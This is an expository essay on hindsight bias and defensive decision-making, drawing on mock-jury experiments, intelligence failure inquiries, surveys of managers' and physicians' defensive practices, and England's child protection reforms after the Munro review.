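Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can judge a past decision without being influenced by its outcome. Seventy-six students at Stanford listened to a 30-minute recording with slides about a new drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, the city needed a bridge operator only to raise the bridge if ice and debris threatened to cause a flood. One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing and decided whether to hire an operator for the winter. Two other groups heard the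 same evidence as a trial, in which the city had not hired an operator, a barge had stuck under the bridge and a flood had damaged a bakery. These groups had to hold the city liable if the flood had been probable enough to justify the expense of an operator.

Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* reports that 24 percent of the planning group wanted to hire an operator, while 56.9 percent of the people in the two trial groups thought the city should have done so. These percentages are consistent with 6 of 25 people and 29 of 51. With groups this small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 54 percentage points. Both trial groups also judged the flood more probable than the planning group did.

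Some of this change might be reasonable if the jurors had been asked whether the city should hire an operator now. Suppose an operator costs $75,000 a winter and a flood would cost $500,000, so hiring one makes sense if the yearly risk is above 15 percent. The city thinks the risk is either 2 or 20 percent, with equal chances. The average is 11 percent, so it does not hire an operator. If a flood comes in the first winter, the higher figure becomes much more likely, and the estimate for the next winter rises to about 18 percent. The city should now hire an operator, although it was right not to do so a year earlier. A juror who judges the earlier decision by the later estimate will find the city negligent.

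In one of the trial groups, the judge warned the jurors about hindsight and told them to imagine other ways things could have turned out. This made no significant difference, though with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Kamin and Rachlinski had some reason to expect a benefit, because earlier researchers had reduced the bias by having people consider alternative outcomes. Asking people to try harder, paying them for unbiased answers and simply warning them had all failed in earlier studies.

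The same problem affects judgments about rules of procedure. Kamin and Rachlinski describe an experiment by Casper, Benedict and Perry in which students and people called for jury service assessed a lawsuit over an illegal police search. Both groups sympathized more with the person suing if the police had found nothing, although the officers had followed the same steps in either case and the legality of a search does not depend on what the police find.

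### When the risk is already on file

In the blame model, an analyst who makes an error receives 10 units of blame without a record and 4 with one. Research on auditors suggests that this is too simple, because some records increase the blame.

An auditor checking a company's accounts may list fraud risks before deciding what to investigate, and may still miss a fraud. In an experiment that Reffett published in 2010, people judging such cases were more likely to hold auditors liable if the auditors had identified the fraud as a risk and investigated it than if they had done neither. *The Relative Effects of Identifying Versus Investigating Fraud Risks* reports this result and notes that commentators had worried about it for years. The experiment came from Reffett's 2007 dissertation, *Can Identifying and Investigating Fraud Risks Increase Auditors' Liability*, which based the prediction on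 theories of how people assign causes and compare events with what they consider normal. People can easily imagine that an auditor who was already looking in the right place could have found the fraud.

The jurors may have had sensible reasons. An auditor who knows about a risk has less excuse for missing it, and a search that finds nothing may have been a poor search. Each juror also saw only one auditor, as in a real trial. Jurors who compared the two auditors might well have preferred the one who had looked.

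The reactor file also lists the true explanation. A sympathetic supervisor would see careful work, but a hostile one could say that she had the answer in front of her and rejected it.

In a slightly modified version of the model, an error brings the analyst 12 units of blame if the file contains the true explanation and 4 if it does not. Using the method that is right 65 percent of the time is still safer for her than trusting her own judgment without a record, as long as the true explanation is in the file for fewer than about 57 percent of her errors. But a good list of hypotheses should usually include the true one. An analyst who cares only about blame could keep it at 4 units per error by leaving alarming possibilities off the list, which would make the analysis worse. She would not do this if reviewers punished omissions as severely as rejected warnings.

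Several other experiments bear on which features of a record help:

- **A precise rule.** Sennetti, Becker and Lawrence (2011), in *Does the Change to Principles-Based Accounting Increase Juror Assessments of Auditor Liability?*, found that jurors judged auditors more harshly if they had relied on an accounting standard based on broad principles than if they had relied on one with detailed rules. Hindsight bias contributed to this, but the size of the client's loss did not. A required matrix may therefore protect an analyst better than a general duty to consider alternatives.
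- **A public warning.** Auditors in the US must tell investors which parts of an audit were especially difficult to judge. Many feared that this would increase their liability. Brasel, Doxey and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Disclosure Preceding Negative Outcomes*, reported that it can reduce it in some conditions, because jurors think the investor could have seen the problem coming. An analyst who puts her doubts in the published report shares the risk with her readers, which she does not do if the doubts stay in her file.
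- **Visible reasoning.** Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and colleagues (2016) in which drawing people's attention to a decision maker's intentions before they judged the decision reduced outcome bias. This is the most direct support for the idea that a record of reasoning protects its author.

Even following official advice may not protect decision-makers. Joe, Luippold and Sanderson (2018), in *How Following Regulatory Guidance Can Increase Auditors’ Litigation Risk Exposure*, argue that auditors can increase their risk of being sued by following their regulator's recommendations.

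Sometimes an AI tool creates the record, as in a study by Bernstein and colleagues (2025) in NEJM AI. They asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. More jurors sided with the patient if an AI tool had flagged the abnormality than if the tool had missed it too. Telling jurors how often the tool was wrong made them more lenient toward the radiologist. The radiologist is in a similar position to the auditor who had listed the fraud, but cannot leave the warning out of the file.

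The participants in these experiments acted as jurors and knew little about auditing or radiology, whereas an analyst usually answers to managers who have done her job. Caplan's study of anesthesiologists shows that expertise does not remove the effect of outcomes, but no experiment described here tested how intelligence managers react to a matrix that includes the correct answer.

### What the inquiries blamed

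The study of hindsight began partly with an intelligence failure. In *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff recalls the influence of Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, which described how people blamed the Navy's commander for missing signals that had been buried in noise. Wohlstetter observed that a signal is always clear after the event, because everyone then knows which disaster it pointed to.

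The 9/11 Commission quoted the same observation in its 2004 report. It began its chapter on the lessons of the attacks by admitting that it had "the benefit and the handicap of hindsight", then concluded that the government had failed in imagination, policy, capabilities and management. It found that the CIA's counterterrorism centre had not analysed from the enemy's point of view how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon. After Pearl Harbor, the commission said, agencies had developed methods for warning of surprise attack but had not really tried them against terrorism. It wanted the government to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination".

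The Iraq inquiries examined the opposite error, a warning about weapons that did not exist. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that most of the major judgments in the October 2002 estimate either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. Analysts had shared the assumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes. They had built new assessments on old ones without carrying forward the uncertainty, and the agencies had not used their formal methods for challenging assumptions. The committee also blamed managers for not encouraging analysts to question their assumptions and consider alternatives.

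The presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reached similar conclusions in March 2005. It gave three main causes: poor collection, serious errors of analysis, and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumptions. Its recommendations included keeping sourced copies of agencies' analysis, so that readers could check the evidence and find judgments based on reports that had since proved unreliable.

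The Iraq inquiries blamed analysts partly for what was missing from the record, while Reffett's jurors blamed auditors for what was in it. Analysts who expect an inquiry therefore have reason to write down more assumptions and alternatives than they otherwise would, though expecting a jury may be a reason to write down fewer. Intelligence analysts face inquiries much more often than juries, which may help explain why their agencies chose visible procedures. Congress passed the 2004 act after the 9/11 Commission and the Senate committee had reported, and Directive 203 followed in 2007, after all three inquiries.

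However, the claim that hindsight drove the recommendations is an inference. Some of the criticisms did not depend on how things turned out. In October 2002, a reader could have compared the Iraq estimate with the underlying reports and found that it claimed too much. The Silberman-Robb commission also tried to judge the reasoning separately from the result. It did not fault analysts for suspecting, from Saddam Hussein's past conduct, that he had kept some weapons, or for failing to discover what only a few Iraqis knew, but it thought they should have been less wrong and more open about what they did not know.

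Baron and Hershey remark that governments rarely set up inquiries into decisions that turned out well. An inquiry that looks only at failures cannot establish whether a missing procedure caused them, since the successes may have lacked it too. In the RAND review, 45 of 63 published reports showed no sign of a structured technique. If one of the 63, picked at random, had preceded a disaster, an inquiry would have had about a 70 percent chance of finding no sign of one, whether or not it would have helped.

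Related findings make it plausible that hindsight plays a role. Meuer (2022) reports that hindsight bias occurs in written accounts such as Wikipedia articles as well as in individual judgments, so even a long, careful report may show it. Aiyer and colleagues also cite research on basketball coaches, who were more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was so narrow that they could learn almost nothing from it. Governments may likewise change their procedures after a failure that the old procedures could not have prevented.

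Researchers could test this by giving experienced reviewers the October 2002 estimate, or a similar one about an invented country, with the underlying reports. Half would learn that inspectors later found the weapons, and half that they found none. If the second group asked for many more new procedures than the first, knowing the outcome would be affecting their view of the method. If both groups objected equally to the unstated assumptions, the inquiries' criticisms would have a firmer basis than hindsight.

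## Defensive decisions in management and medicine

The analysts RAND interviewed did not cite protection from blame as a reason for using structured techniques. Many managers and physicians do admit to a similar motive. They make what researchers call a defensive decision when they choose an option that is safer for themselves over the one they think is best for the organization or the patient. Researchers have mostly studied these decisions by asking people about them, but in medicine they have also compared what doctors do when patients can sue and when they cannot.

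### A survey of 950 managers

Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.* (short for "cover your ass"), surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They told the managers that decision makers in organizations frequently pass over the best option for the organization and choose one that protects themselves, then asked how many of their ten most important decisions in the previous year had "a defensive component". The average was 2.5. Eighty percent of the managers reported at least one defensive decision, and 17 percent reported at least five. Such decisions were common at all six levels of the hierarchy.

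The wording told managers that defensive decisions are frequent, which may have made it easier for them to be honest or made them feel that a low number would look odd. "A defensive component" is also a looser test than the definition, so a manager who hired the best candidate but got a second signature in case the hire went badly could reasonably count that decision. But people also forget or hide their own failings, and the researchers consider 2.5 a conservative figure.

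The managers were not a random sample. The head of the administration's training academy emailed the head of each section, who was supposed to forward the invitation to managers one level down, and so on. Anyone who ignored the email cut off everyone below. The administration has about 20,000 managers with staff, and the researchers estimate that between 1,500 and 2,700 received the invitation. The higher figure assumes that a tenth of the managers at each level did not pass it on, but it seems too low, because losing a tenth at each of six levels should still leave more than 10,000 recipients. The 950 managers may therefore be more than half of those who received the email or fewer than one in ten.

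Artinger and colleagues argue that superiors who feared embarrassing answers would not have forwarded the email, so the survey probably understates the problem. But managers annoyed by how their administration makes decisions also have more reason to spend 15 minutes answering questions about it, which would make the survey overstate the problem.

The managers also rated how their teams treat failure, including whether the team's first response to an error is to search for the person responsible, and whether someone who makes an error would be well advised to hide it. Managers in more forgiving teams reported fewer defensive decisions, with a correlation of −0.31, so this measure accounts for about a tenth of the differences between managers. Fear of blame may cause the defensive decisions, or managers who decide defensively may describe their teams as harsh to excuse it. The researchers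 say that an experiment would be needed to tell. They also write that older managers make more defensive decisions and experienced managers fewer, but their regression coefficients show the opposite.

In the managers' own examples, fear of blame was only one of the motives for defensive decisions. Of 298 usable examples, 35 percent were about avoiding conflict and 19 percent about giving in to superiors. To avoid a fight, one manager kept a senior colleague who was harming the team, and parts of the team's services then stalled for 16 months. Another, under pressure from superiors, gave a job to a weaker internal candidate. A third kept a bad IT contractor because finding a new one took effort, which looks more like inertia than self-protection. Unlike physicians, most of the managers did not see legal consequences as an important reason for deciding defensively.

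### Consultants as cover

Managers can also protect themselves with a procedure they buy from someone else. Artinger and colleagues describe managers who have already decided what to do but hire a consulting firm so they can blame it if the decision fails. The organization would be better off if the managers defended the decision themselves and saved the fee. This is an illustration, and the survey did not measure how often it happens.

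Managers sometimes hire consultants, at the organization's expense, to justify a decision they have already made, much as an analyst might fill in a matrix after reaching her conclusion. They also hire consultants because they lack expertise or because a board will listen to an outsider, and the contract alone does not show which reason applied. An auditor could check whether the manager had committed to a plan before the consultants started, whether the brief included the preferred answer, and what happened when the consultants disagreed.

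Like other advocates of process accountability, Artinger and colleagues recommend that organizations reward the quality of the process rather than the result. This could make hiring consultants a more attractive way to avoid blame, since a commissioned report looks like careful process. Another reason for caution is that people judged on process in the forecasting tournament made less accurate forecasts than those judged on results.

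People sometimes protect themselves by leaving no record. According to *Defensive decision making* (Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues, 2021), members of the European Council sometimes decide by consensus because a formal vote would show who had disagreed with the majority. Marx-Fleck and colleagues also questioned 153 people twice and found that those who felt safe admitting mistakes were less likely to decide defensively, while those who feared losing their jobs were more likely to.

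### Putting a price on defensive management

*Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that the 2018 survey called for. In it, 315 managers in a large organization responded to scenarios in which the organization's interest conflicted with their own. They made more defensive choices when they had neither a team in which people can take risks without punishment nor an honest and consistent leader. Such a leader made up for a team that lacked this safety. According to *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace*, a student summary by Tran, Nandula and colleagues (2025), about 18 percent of the managers made the most defensive choices when both were missing, compared with 12 percent when only the safe team was missing. The managers rated how likely they would be to make each decision, so the experiment measured intentions.

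The researchers also estimated that defensive decisions cost the organization opportunities worth 10.8 percent of its annual revenue. Tran and colleagues give the main assumptions. Managers said that 20 percent of their own most important decisions in the past year had been defensive, and guessed about 34 percent for their colleagues. They thought a defensive choice was worth about 70 percent as much as the best one, a loss of 30 percent. Multiplying these gives:

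| Whose decisions | Share that were defensive | Value lost each time | Value lost overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's own | 20% | 30% | 6.0% |
| Colleagues' | 34% | 30% | 10.2% |

The published figure is close to the lower row, so it probably depends mostly on what managers believe about each other. They may see their colleagues' motives more clearly than their own, or judge those motives more harshly.

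The estimate also assumes that revenue rises and falls with the quality of important decisions. Tran and colleagues describe the organization as a German public administration, and a public body's tax revenue does not fall by a tenth when it hires a weaker candidate. The 10.8 percent is better understood as the managers' opinion of how much value defensive decisions waste.

### What physicians report

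Medical researchers have studied defensive decisions for longer, and they distinguish two kinds. In assurance behaviour, a doctor orders tests, treatments or referrals of little medical value, hoping to prevent a lawsuit or to show that the care was adequate. In avoidance behaviour, a doctor stays away from risky procedures or patients.

In the best-known survey, Studdert and colleagues questioned Pennsylvania physicians in May 2003, when malpractice insurance was unstable. The physicians worked in six specialties with many lawsuits, such as neurosurgery and obstetrics. Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits* reports that 824 physicians replied, 65 percent of those asked, and that 93 percent of them practised defensive medicine. Even if none of the others did, the share would be about 60 percent. Forty-two percent of respondents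 had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up trauma surgery or avoiding patients who seemed likely to sue. When defensive physicians described their most recent defensive act, 43 percent mentioned a clinically unnecessary scan.

*Physician spending and subsequent risk of malpractice claims* notes that the 93 percent includes anyone who practised this way "sometimes or often", so a doctor who orders one unnecessary scan a month might be counted with one who orders five a day. In a recent survey of 211 physicians, *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan* found that 84.4 percent practised defensive medicine, but their average score for how often they did so was only 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5.

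Most other recent work also relies on doctors' self-reports. *The Mediating Role of Working Hours* found a correlation of 0.695 between hospital residents' fear of malpractice claims and their defensive practices. This correlation is strong, but both measures came from questionnaires, and anxious residents may score high on both.

Some recent studies count paperwork as a defensive act. Emergency physicians in Türkiye listed extra documentation among their most common defensive practices, according to *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*. *Perceptions of Medical Malpractice Liability and Informed Consent Among Hospital Healthcare Workers* includes excessive detail written "for the file" in its definition of assurance behaviour. Such documentation is the closest parallel in medicine to an analyst completing a matrix for her supervisor.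 Longer notes can also help the patient's next doctor, so they are weaker evidence of a defensive motive than a scan the doctor considers useless.

### From doctors to dollars

Estimates of what defensive medicine costs the United States range from a few percent of health spending to about 30 percent. In 2010 Tom Price, a congressman and orthopedic surgeon, suggested 26 percent, according to The Fiscal Times' *How Much Does Fear Malpractice Lawsuits Drive Health Care Costs* (2018). Artinger and colleagues cite a figure of 30 percent from a company's paper on physicians' views of the cost.

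Mello, Chandra and colleagues (2010) gave a much lower estimate in *National Costs Of The Medical Liability System*. They put the cost of the whole liability system at $55.6 billion in 2008 dollars, or 2.4 percent of health spending. According to HealthDay's *Annual Medical Liability Costs Surpass $50 Billion*, defensive medicine made up $45.59 billion of this, and administrative costs and payments to patients made up nearly all the rest. Defensive medicine would therefore be about 2 percent of health spending, though later articles sometimes give its cost as the full $55 billion. Mello and colleagues warned, in a passage that McKnight's quotes, that their figures for defensive medicine rested on "substantial assumptions and extrapolations".

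Data on individual orders show how defensive medicine by 93 percent of doctors can account for only a few percent of spending. *Internal Medicine Residents and the Practice of Defensive Medicine* cites a study in which 28 percent of physicians' orders, and 13 percent of costs, were judged at least partly defensive. Defensive orders therefore cost, on average, roughly 40 percent as much as other orders. A review article titled *Defensive Medicine* divides what appears to be the same 13 percent into 2.9 percent purely defensive and 10.1 percent somewhat defensive.

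| What the number counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Physicians in high-risk specialties who say they practise defensively | 93% |
| Orders that are at least partly defensive | 28% |
| Costs that are at least partly defensive | 13% |
| Costs that are purely defensive | 2.9% |

The table's rows come from different groups of doctors, so it is only a rough guide. Still, most defensive orders appear to have had some medical purpose too. A doctor who orders a scan partly for the patient and partly for legal protection might order it even if nobody could sue.

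The extra care may protect doctors from malpractice claims. *Defensive Medicine* describes a study in which doctors who spent an average of $39,379 per hospital stay had a 0.3 percent chance of a claim per year, compared with 1.5 percent for those who spent $19,725. If the spending caused the whole difference, a doctor with 100 hospital patients a year would use about $2 million of extra care, paid for by insurers and patients, to reduce the yearly chance of a claim by 1.2 percentage points. However, the high-spending doctors may have harmed fewer patients, or worked in hospitals whose patients were less inclined to sue.

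### What doctors do when the law changes

If doctors order tests to protect themselves, they should order fewer when they are less likely to be sued, even if their patients are just as ill. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, Kessler and McClellan (1996) tested this with data on all elderly patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990 under Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. Reforms that directly reduced the liability pressure on doctors, such as caps on damages, lowered spending on these patients by 5 to 9 percent, without substantial effects on deaths or complications.

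Kessler and McClellan's later study, *Medical Liability, Managed Care, and Defensive Medicine* (2000), found that for patients with milder heart disease, liability reforms saved less where many people had managed care, in which insurers control treatment more closely. Insurers may already have been refusing some of the care that doctors would otherwise have ordered defensively.

Caps still leave doctors open to lawsuits. The US military offers a stronger test, because some of its patients cannot sue at all:

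| Patient | Treatment on a military base | Treatment in a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| On active duty | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Family member or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

Frakes and Gruber (2019) used this difference in *Defensive Medicine*. As an invented example, if families' care costs 2 percent less on base than off it and service members' care costs 7 percent less, the 2 percent reflects other differences between base and civilian hospitals, and the remaining 5 percent is the effect of immunity from lawsuits. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which sent many service members to places where they could sue.

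NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that patients who could not sue received about 5 percent less inpatient care, a result found with two methods. The records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. Most of the difference was in diagnosis, where these patients had 22 percent less testing. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that they did worse on measures such as deaths and readmissions, though they call their findings suggestive. Service members are healthier than most patients, and military doctors are more likely to be on a salary, so they may gain less from ordering tests than doctors who charge for each one.

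Fear of lawsuits does not always lead to more treatment. *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* applied the military comparison to childbirth, partly by comparing births to the same mother. It reports suggestive evidence that doctors performed more caesareans when the mother could not sue. One explanation is that a caesarean can itself injure the mother, so a doctor who fears a lawsuit may avoid it. If lawsuits lead to more tests but fewer risky procedures, total spending understates how much they change care.

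Emergency doctors in three American states hardly changed how they practised after the law made malpractice much harder to prove. Between 2003 and 2005, Texas, Georgia and South Carolina began to require most patients who sued over emergency care to prove gross negligence, which is much more serious than ordinary carelessness. In 2014 Daniel Waxman and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that doctors in these states did not order fewer CT or MRI scans for Medicare patients afterwards, or admit fewer of them to hospital. Charges per visit fell by 3.6 percent in Georgia and did not fall in the other two states.

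Emergency doctors may order scans mainly because they have little time and do not know the patient, or because they fear missing a fatal illness whether or not anyone sues. They may also not have known about the new law or trusted it. If either of the first two explanations is right, doctors who call a scan defensive may be protecting themselves from guilt or a colleague's criticism, and changing liability law would not remove those concerns.

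### Why the two kinds of evidence differ in size

Studdert's survey counts the doctors who ever act defensively, while the military study estimates how much less care patients receive when they cannot sue. The 5 percent is a share of hospital spending, which is roughly a third of US health spending. Even if the result applied to every hospital, the saving would be under 2 percent of the total, close to the figure from Mello and colleagues.

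Doctors may also overstate the role of lawsuits. The Pennsylvania physicians answered the survey during an insurance crisis, when many doctors wanted the law changed and high figures helped their case. Doctors who earn money from each test may also be more comfortable blaming lawyers for their testing. However, money does not seem to explain everything. *The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage* cites behavioural data in which the threat of liability led physicians to provide more services under every payment system.

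Natural experiments can instead underestimate defensive medicine. Doctors on military bases treat both service members, who cannot sue, and their families, who can, and they may not change their habits from one patient to the next. Many of these habits probably come from training in places where lawsuits are common. If both groups receive somewhat defensive care, the measured difference between them is too small. Results also depend on how researchers measure the risk of lawsuits, and studies that use state reforms have given inconsistent answers, according to *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates*.

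The natural experiments are better evidence of how much medical care would change if liability law did. They do not measure everything doctors do to protect themselves, and changes in liability law cannot show how managers or intelligence analysts behave when they fear their superiors more than a court. On the available evidence, fear of lawsuits changes a modest share of medical care, mostly tests. A completed test leaves a record that the doctor checked, much as a completed matrix does for an analyst.

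### Do guidelines improve care or only make it uniform?

Studdert and colleagues recommended clinical guidelines for the situations that most often lead to defensive medicine. A recent German review, *Defensive medicine in dermatological practice*, connects defensive medicine with unclear guidelines and a poor culture of dealing with errors. Some reformers would go further and legally protect doctors who follow a guideline, so that they could leave out a useless scan without fear of being sued.

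Suppose 1,000 patients come to a clinic with an ordinary headache, and 20 of them have unusual features that make a scan worthwhile. Without a guideline, a doctor who fears blame scans all 1,000. If a guideline advises against scans for headaches and protects those who follow it, the same doctor scans nobody, which avoids 980 useless scans but misses 20 useful ones. A doctor who cared only about the patients would scan just the 20, despite the guideline. As in the blame model, doctors are protected for following the method whether or not it is right for the patient, so the result depends on how good the guideline is and how well it covers exceptions.

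Changes in the legal standard of care provide the nearest thing to a test. American courts once compared a doctor mainly with other doctors in the same area, but many states later adopted a national standard. Frakes (2013) found that this change closed 30 to 50 percent of the gap between a state's use of various treatments and tests and the national rate. Doctors moved toward whatever the law treated as normal, but he found no change in patients' health. As in the herding example, doctors are blamed less for a mistake that others also make, so a national standard gives them an incentive to follow national practice.

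Frakes later studied quality of care with the physician and economist Anupam Jena. They found signs that care improved when the new standard was higher than the old one, but no sign that it got worse when the new standard was lower. This suggests that legal protection for following a guideline could improve care where doctors fall short of the guideline, and would mostly reduce variation where they already meet it. However, the legal standard in these studies was what other doctors usually do, and a written guideline may be better or worse than that.

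A direct test would publish the same guideline everywhere but legally protect doctors who follow it only in randomly chosen states or hospitals. Researchers would compare how often doctors followed the guideline and how their patients fared. They would have to report separately on patients the guideline did not fit, because a doctor seeking protection has most reason to ignore their differences. If more doctors followed the guideline where it protected them, but patients did no better, the protection would only have standardized care. In *Evaluation of Options for Medical Malpractice System Reform*, Mello and Kachalia (2010) used both evidence and theoretical predictions to assess the leading reform ideas for the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. A trial of this kind would replace some of the predictions about guidelines as legal protection with evidence.

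## Protocols as protection for public officials

Public officials rarely face malpractice suits, but they can lose an election, a post or their reputation over a failure in their department. Political scientists have argued since the 1980s that fear of such losses shapes public policy, including how much officials leave to their staff's judgment.

### Why blame matters more than credit

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about gaining credit for popular ones. He traced this to voters' negativity bias, their tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. For example, a reform that gave 1,000 voters £100 each and took £100 each from 600 others would leave voters £40,000 better off overall. But if one winner in ten switched to the government and one loser in five left it, the government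 would gain 100 votes and lose 120.

According to Weaver, politicians who expect blame keep awkward issues off the agenda, pass hard decisions to someone else, look for scapegoats or join the popular side. They would behave differently if they mainly wanted good policy.

Election results only partly support the idea of this bias. American state governors lose many votes when unemployment rises and gain few when it falls. But voters seem to reward governments for expanding welfare benefits about as much as they punish them for cuts. The argument is stronger for services whose successes nobody sees. Newspapers may keep a child killed by his parents on the front page for weeks, but they don't report on children who stay safe at home.

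Hood sorts the ways of avoiding blame into three families:

| Family | What officials try to change | Example in a child protection service |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | How the public sees a failure | A minister stresses that such deaths are rare |
| Allocation of responsibility | Who has to answer for it | A minister hands supervision to an independent regulator |
| Policy and procedure | How the service works day to day | A department makes staff complete a set form for every family |

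Protocolization replaces individual discretion with written rules and required steps, which protects ministers and frontline staff in different ways. A minister can point out that a rule existed, and a social worker can show that she followed it. But if she had time for only eight of ten required steps, an inquiry can blame her for the other two, while the minister is safer from blame than without the protocol. In *Processes of risk and blame in a police organisation*, a study of a British police force, Farrow (2024) notes that many officers think individuals now carry more of the blame for errors and their organizations less.

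Following a rule can also fail to protect officials from blame. In June 2017, parking wardens caused outrage by issuing £130 fines to cars caught up in the London Bridge terrorist attack, and people blamed them for not using discretion.

### Before and after the failure

Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, distinguish what officials do before a failure from what they do once people are angry. Beforehand, officials try to keep a problem from becoming a public issue and prepare their defence in case it does. For example, officials who decide whether to release potentially dangerous prisoners early often rely on expert commissions to back up their decisions. Afterwards, officials justify themselves, open an inquiry, promise a symbolic reform or demote a subordinate.

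Protocols protect officials almost exclusively when they are in place before a scandal. Officials usually can't rewrite their procedures quickly, and new rules lack credibility if they are introduced during a scandal.

Hinterleitner and Sager model an official's risk as two chances, the chance that a problem becomes a scandal and the chance that the scandal harms the official. To use invented figures, suppose the first is 4 percent and the second is 50 percent, so an official has a 2 percent chance of losing her post. She then introduces a checklist that prevents a quarter of the scandals by catching real mistakes, and the completed forms halve the chance that she loses her post if a scandal occurs.

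| What the checklist does | Chance of a scandal | Chance that it costs her the post | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no checklist) | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| Only prevents mistakes | 3% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Only provides a defence | 4% | 25% | 1% |
| Both | 3% | 25% | 0.75% |

The public benefits from the checklist because it reduces mistakes, but the stronger defence it provides against blame mainly benefits the official. As in the blame model, that defence alone gives her good reason to adopt it.

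An official who hides or delegates a decision in anticipation of blame can't claim the credit if it goes well. Hinterleitner and Sager therefore expect officials to do the most to protect themselves where crises are common and blame is severe.

Protocols may protect politicians less than they think. In survey experiments, Miller and Reeves (2022, *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here*) found that elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because people saw them as better leaders. A social worker has less to gain from accepting blame publicly, since her manager or a disciplinary panel decides what happens to her.

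### The hazard and the reputation

Michael Power's idea of secondary risk management explains why whole organizations, like individual officials, may use checklists to protect themselves. An organization that manages a hazard, such as child abuse, also risks its own reputation if it does so badly. Power argued that experts and organizations increasingly manage this reputational risk as well as the hazard itself. The two risks often call for different work. For example, an extra visit may protect a child, but the department can protect itself with a note explaining why nobody made the visit.

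In 2006 Henry Rothstein, Michael Huber and George Gaskell described how regulators' concern with their own failures spreads, a process they called risk colonization. A regulator sets standards for a hazard and keeps records to show that it is meeting them. These make its own failures easier to see. Because those failures threaten its legitimacy, the regulator starts to manage them as risks too, adding procedures that staff can also breach. Rules can multiply this way even if the original hazard has not increased and no one intends it.

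### English child protection

Child protection in England is among the services that best fit this description. Public inquiries into children's deaths helped to shape its rules for four decades.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | An inquiry reports on Maria Colwell, whose stepfather had killed her. The government sets up local committees and case conferences to share information. |
| 2000 | New national guidance gives social workers 7 working days for an initial assessment of a child and 35 for a fuller "core" assessment. |
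| 2003 | Lord Laming's inquiry into the murder of Victoria Climbié makes 108 recommendations. Parliament reorganizes children's services the next year. |
| 2009 | After the death of the toddler Peter Connelly, Laming makes another 58 recommendations. |
| 2010 | Revised guidance extends the initial assessment to 10 working days. |

During the 2000s, social workers also had to record cases on a computer system that followed nationally designed forms. The assessment deadlines came before Laming's first inquiry, so they were not a response to it. Governments of the time set targets for many public services, and this probably contributed as much to the deadlines as any scandal did.

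In June 2010 the education secretary, Michael Gove, asked Eileen Munro, a professor of social policy and former social worker, to review the system. Ministers pointed out that, unlike earlier reviews, this one did not respond to a specific crisis, and gave this as the reason it proposed less regulation instead of more. Munro (2011), in *The Munro Review of Child Protection*, identified four forces that had shaped the system:

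- the public's understandable reaction when someone kills or seriously harms a child
- a common belief that better practice can remove all uncertainty from the work
- inquiries that focus on professional error without looking far enough into its causes
- performance indicators that directed attention to process over the quality of help.

Munro argued that these forces had together produced a "defensive system" that emphasized procedures and recording so much that it neglected the skills needed to work with families. Practitioners and managers told her that rules and targets left them less time for children and that standardized services could not respond to families' varied needs.

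Munro's sharpest example is the assessment deadlines, which she says "distort practice". Suppose a team has one social worker free on a Tuesday. A new referral, probably minor, is one day short of its deadline. In another family, the assessment finished months ago, and a violent father has just moved back in. If inspectors count late assessments, the manager has a reason to send the social worker to the first family, and the team's figures will be the same whatever happens to the second. Munro still wanted services to act promptly, but throughout their work with a child, including the months after the assessment.

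Munro's evidence makes it credible that compliance took time and attention away from families, but it includes no estimate of how many children suffered as a result. Munro met 250 children and young people, visited local authorities and drew on about 550 responses to a survey by the magazine Community Care. The professionals' complaints were consistent and came from managers as well as front-line staff. But people who answer a trade magazine's survey about bureaucracy are likely to be those who dislike it, and few professionals would ask for more supervision.

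### What the review changed

Munro made 15 recommendations. The government should separate the rules that agencies need in order to work together from guidance that only informs professional judgment. It should drop the nationally designed forms, the assessment deadlines, and the split between initial and core assessments. Inspectors should arrive unannounced and ask whether children had received effective help. Reviews of serious cases should look for causes in the whole system.

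These proposals would have moved child protection away from pure process accountability, but Munro was wary of judging services by results alone. A council that takes few children from their parents may be giving families skilled help, or it may be failing to notice danger. She therefore wanted managers and inspectors to treat such figures as a reason to ask questions.

She also warned the government against adopting only some of the reforms. Removing rules without improving skills would not produce better help, and keeping the rules until services had proved themselves would deny them the chance to do so.

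The government adopted part of this. New guidance in 2013 replaced the two assessments with one, but gave social workers no more than 45 working days to complete it. England also appointed a chief social worker for children and families, as Munro had recommended. The University of Edinburgh's *Munro Review of Child Protection published*, a page on the history of social work, says the extent of real change is still in question.

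The Social Work Action Network's *Critical observations on the Munro Review of Child Protection* objected to the reform itself from the left. It argued that the review put the burden back on front-line social workers, who still lacked the staff, time and support they needed for their high-risk cases. If this is right, giving them discretion could expose them to more blame, because a social worker with 30 families and no protocol has to choose which ones to neglect and can't later defend her choice by saying she followed a rule.

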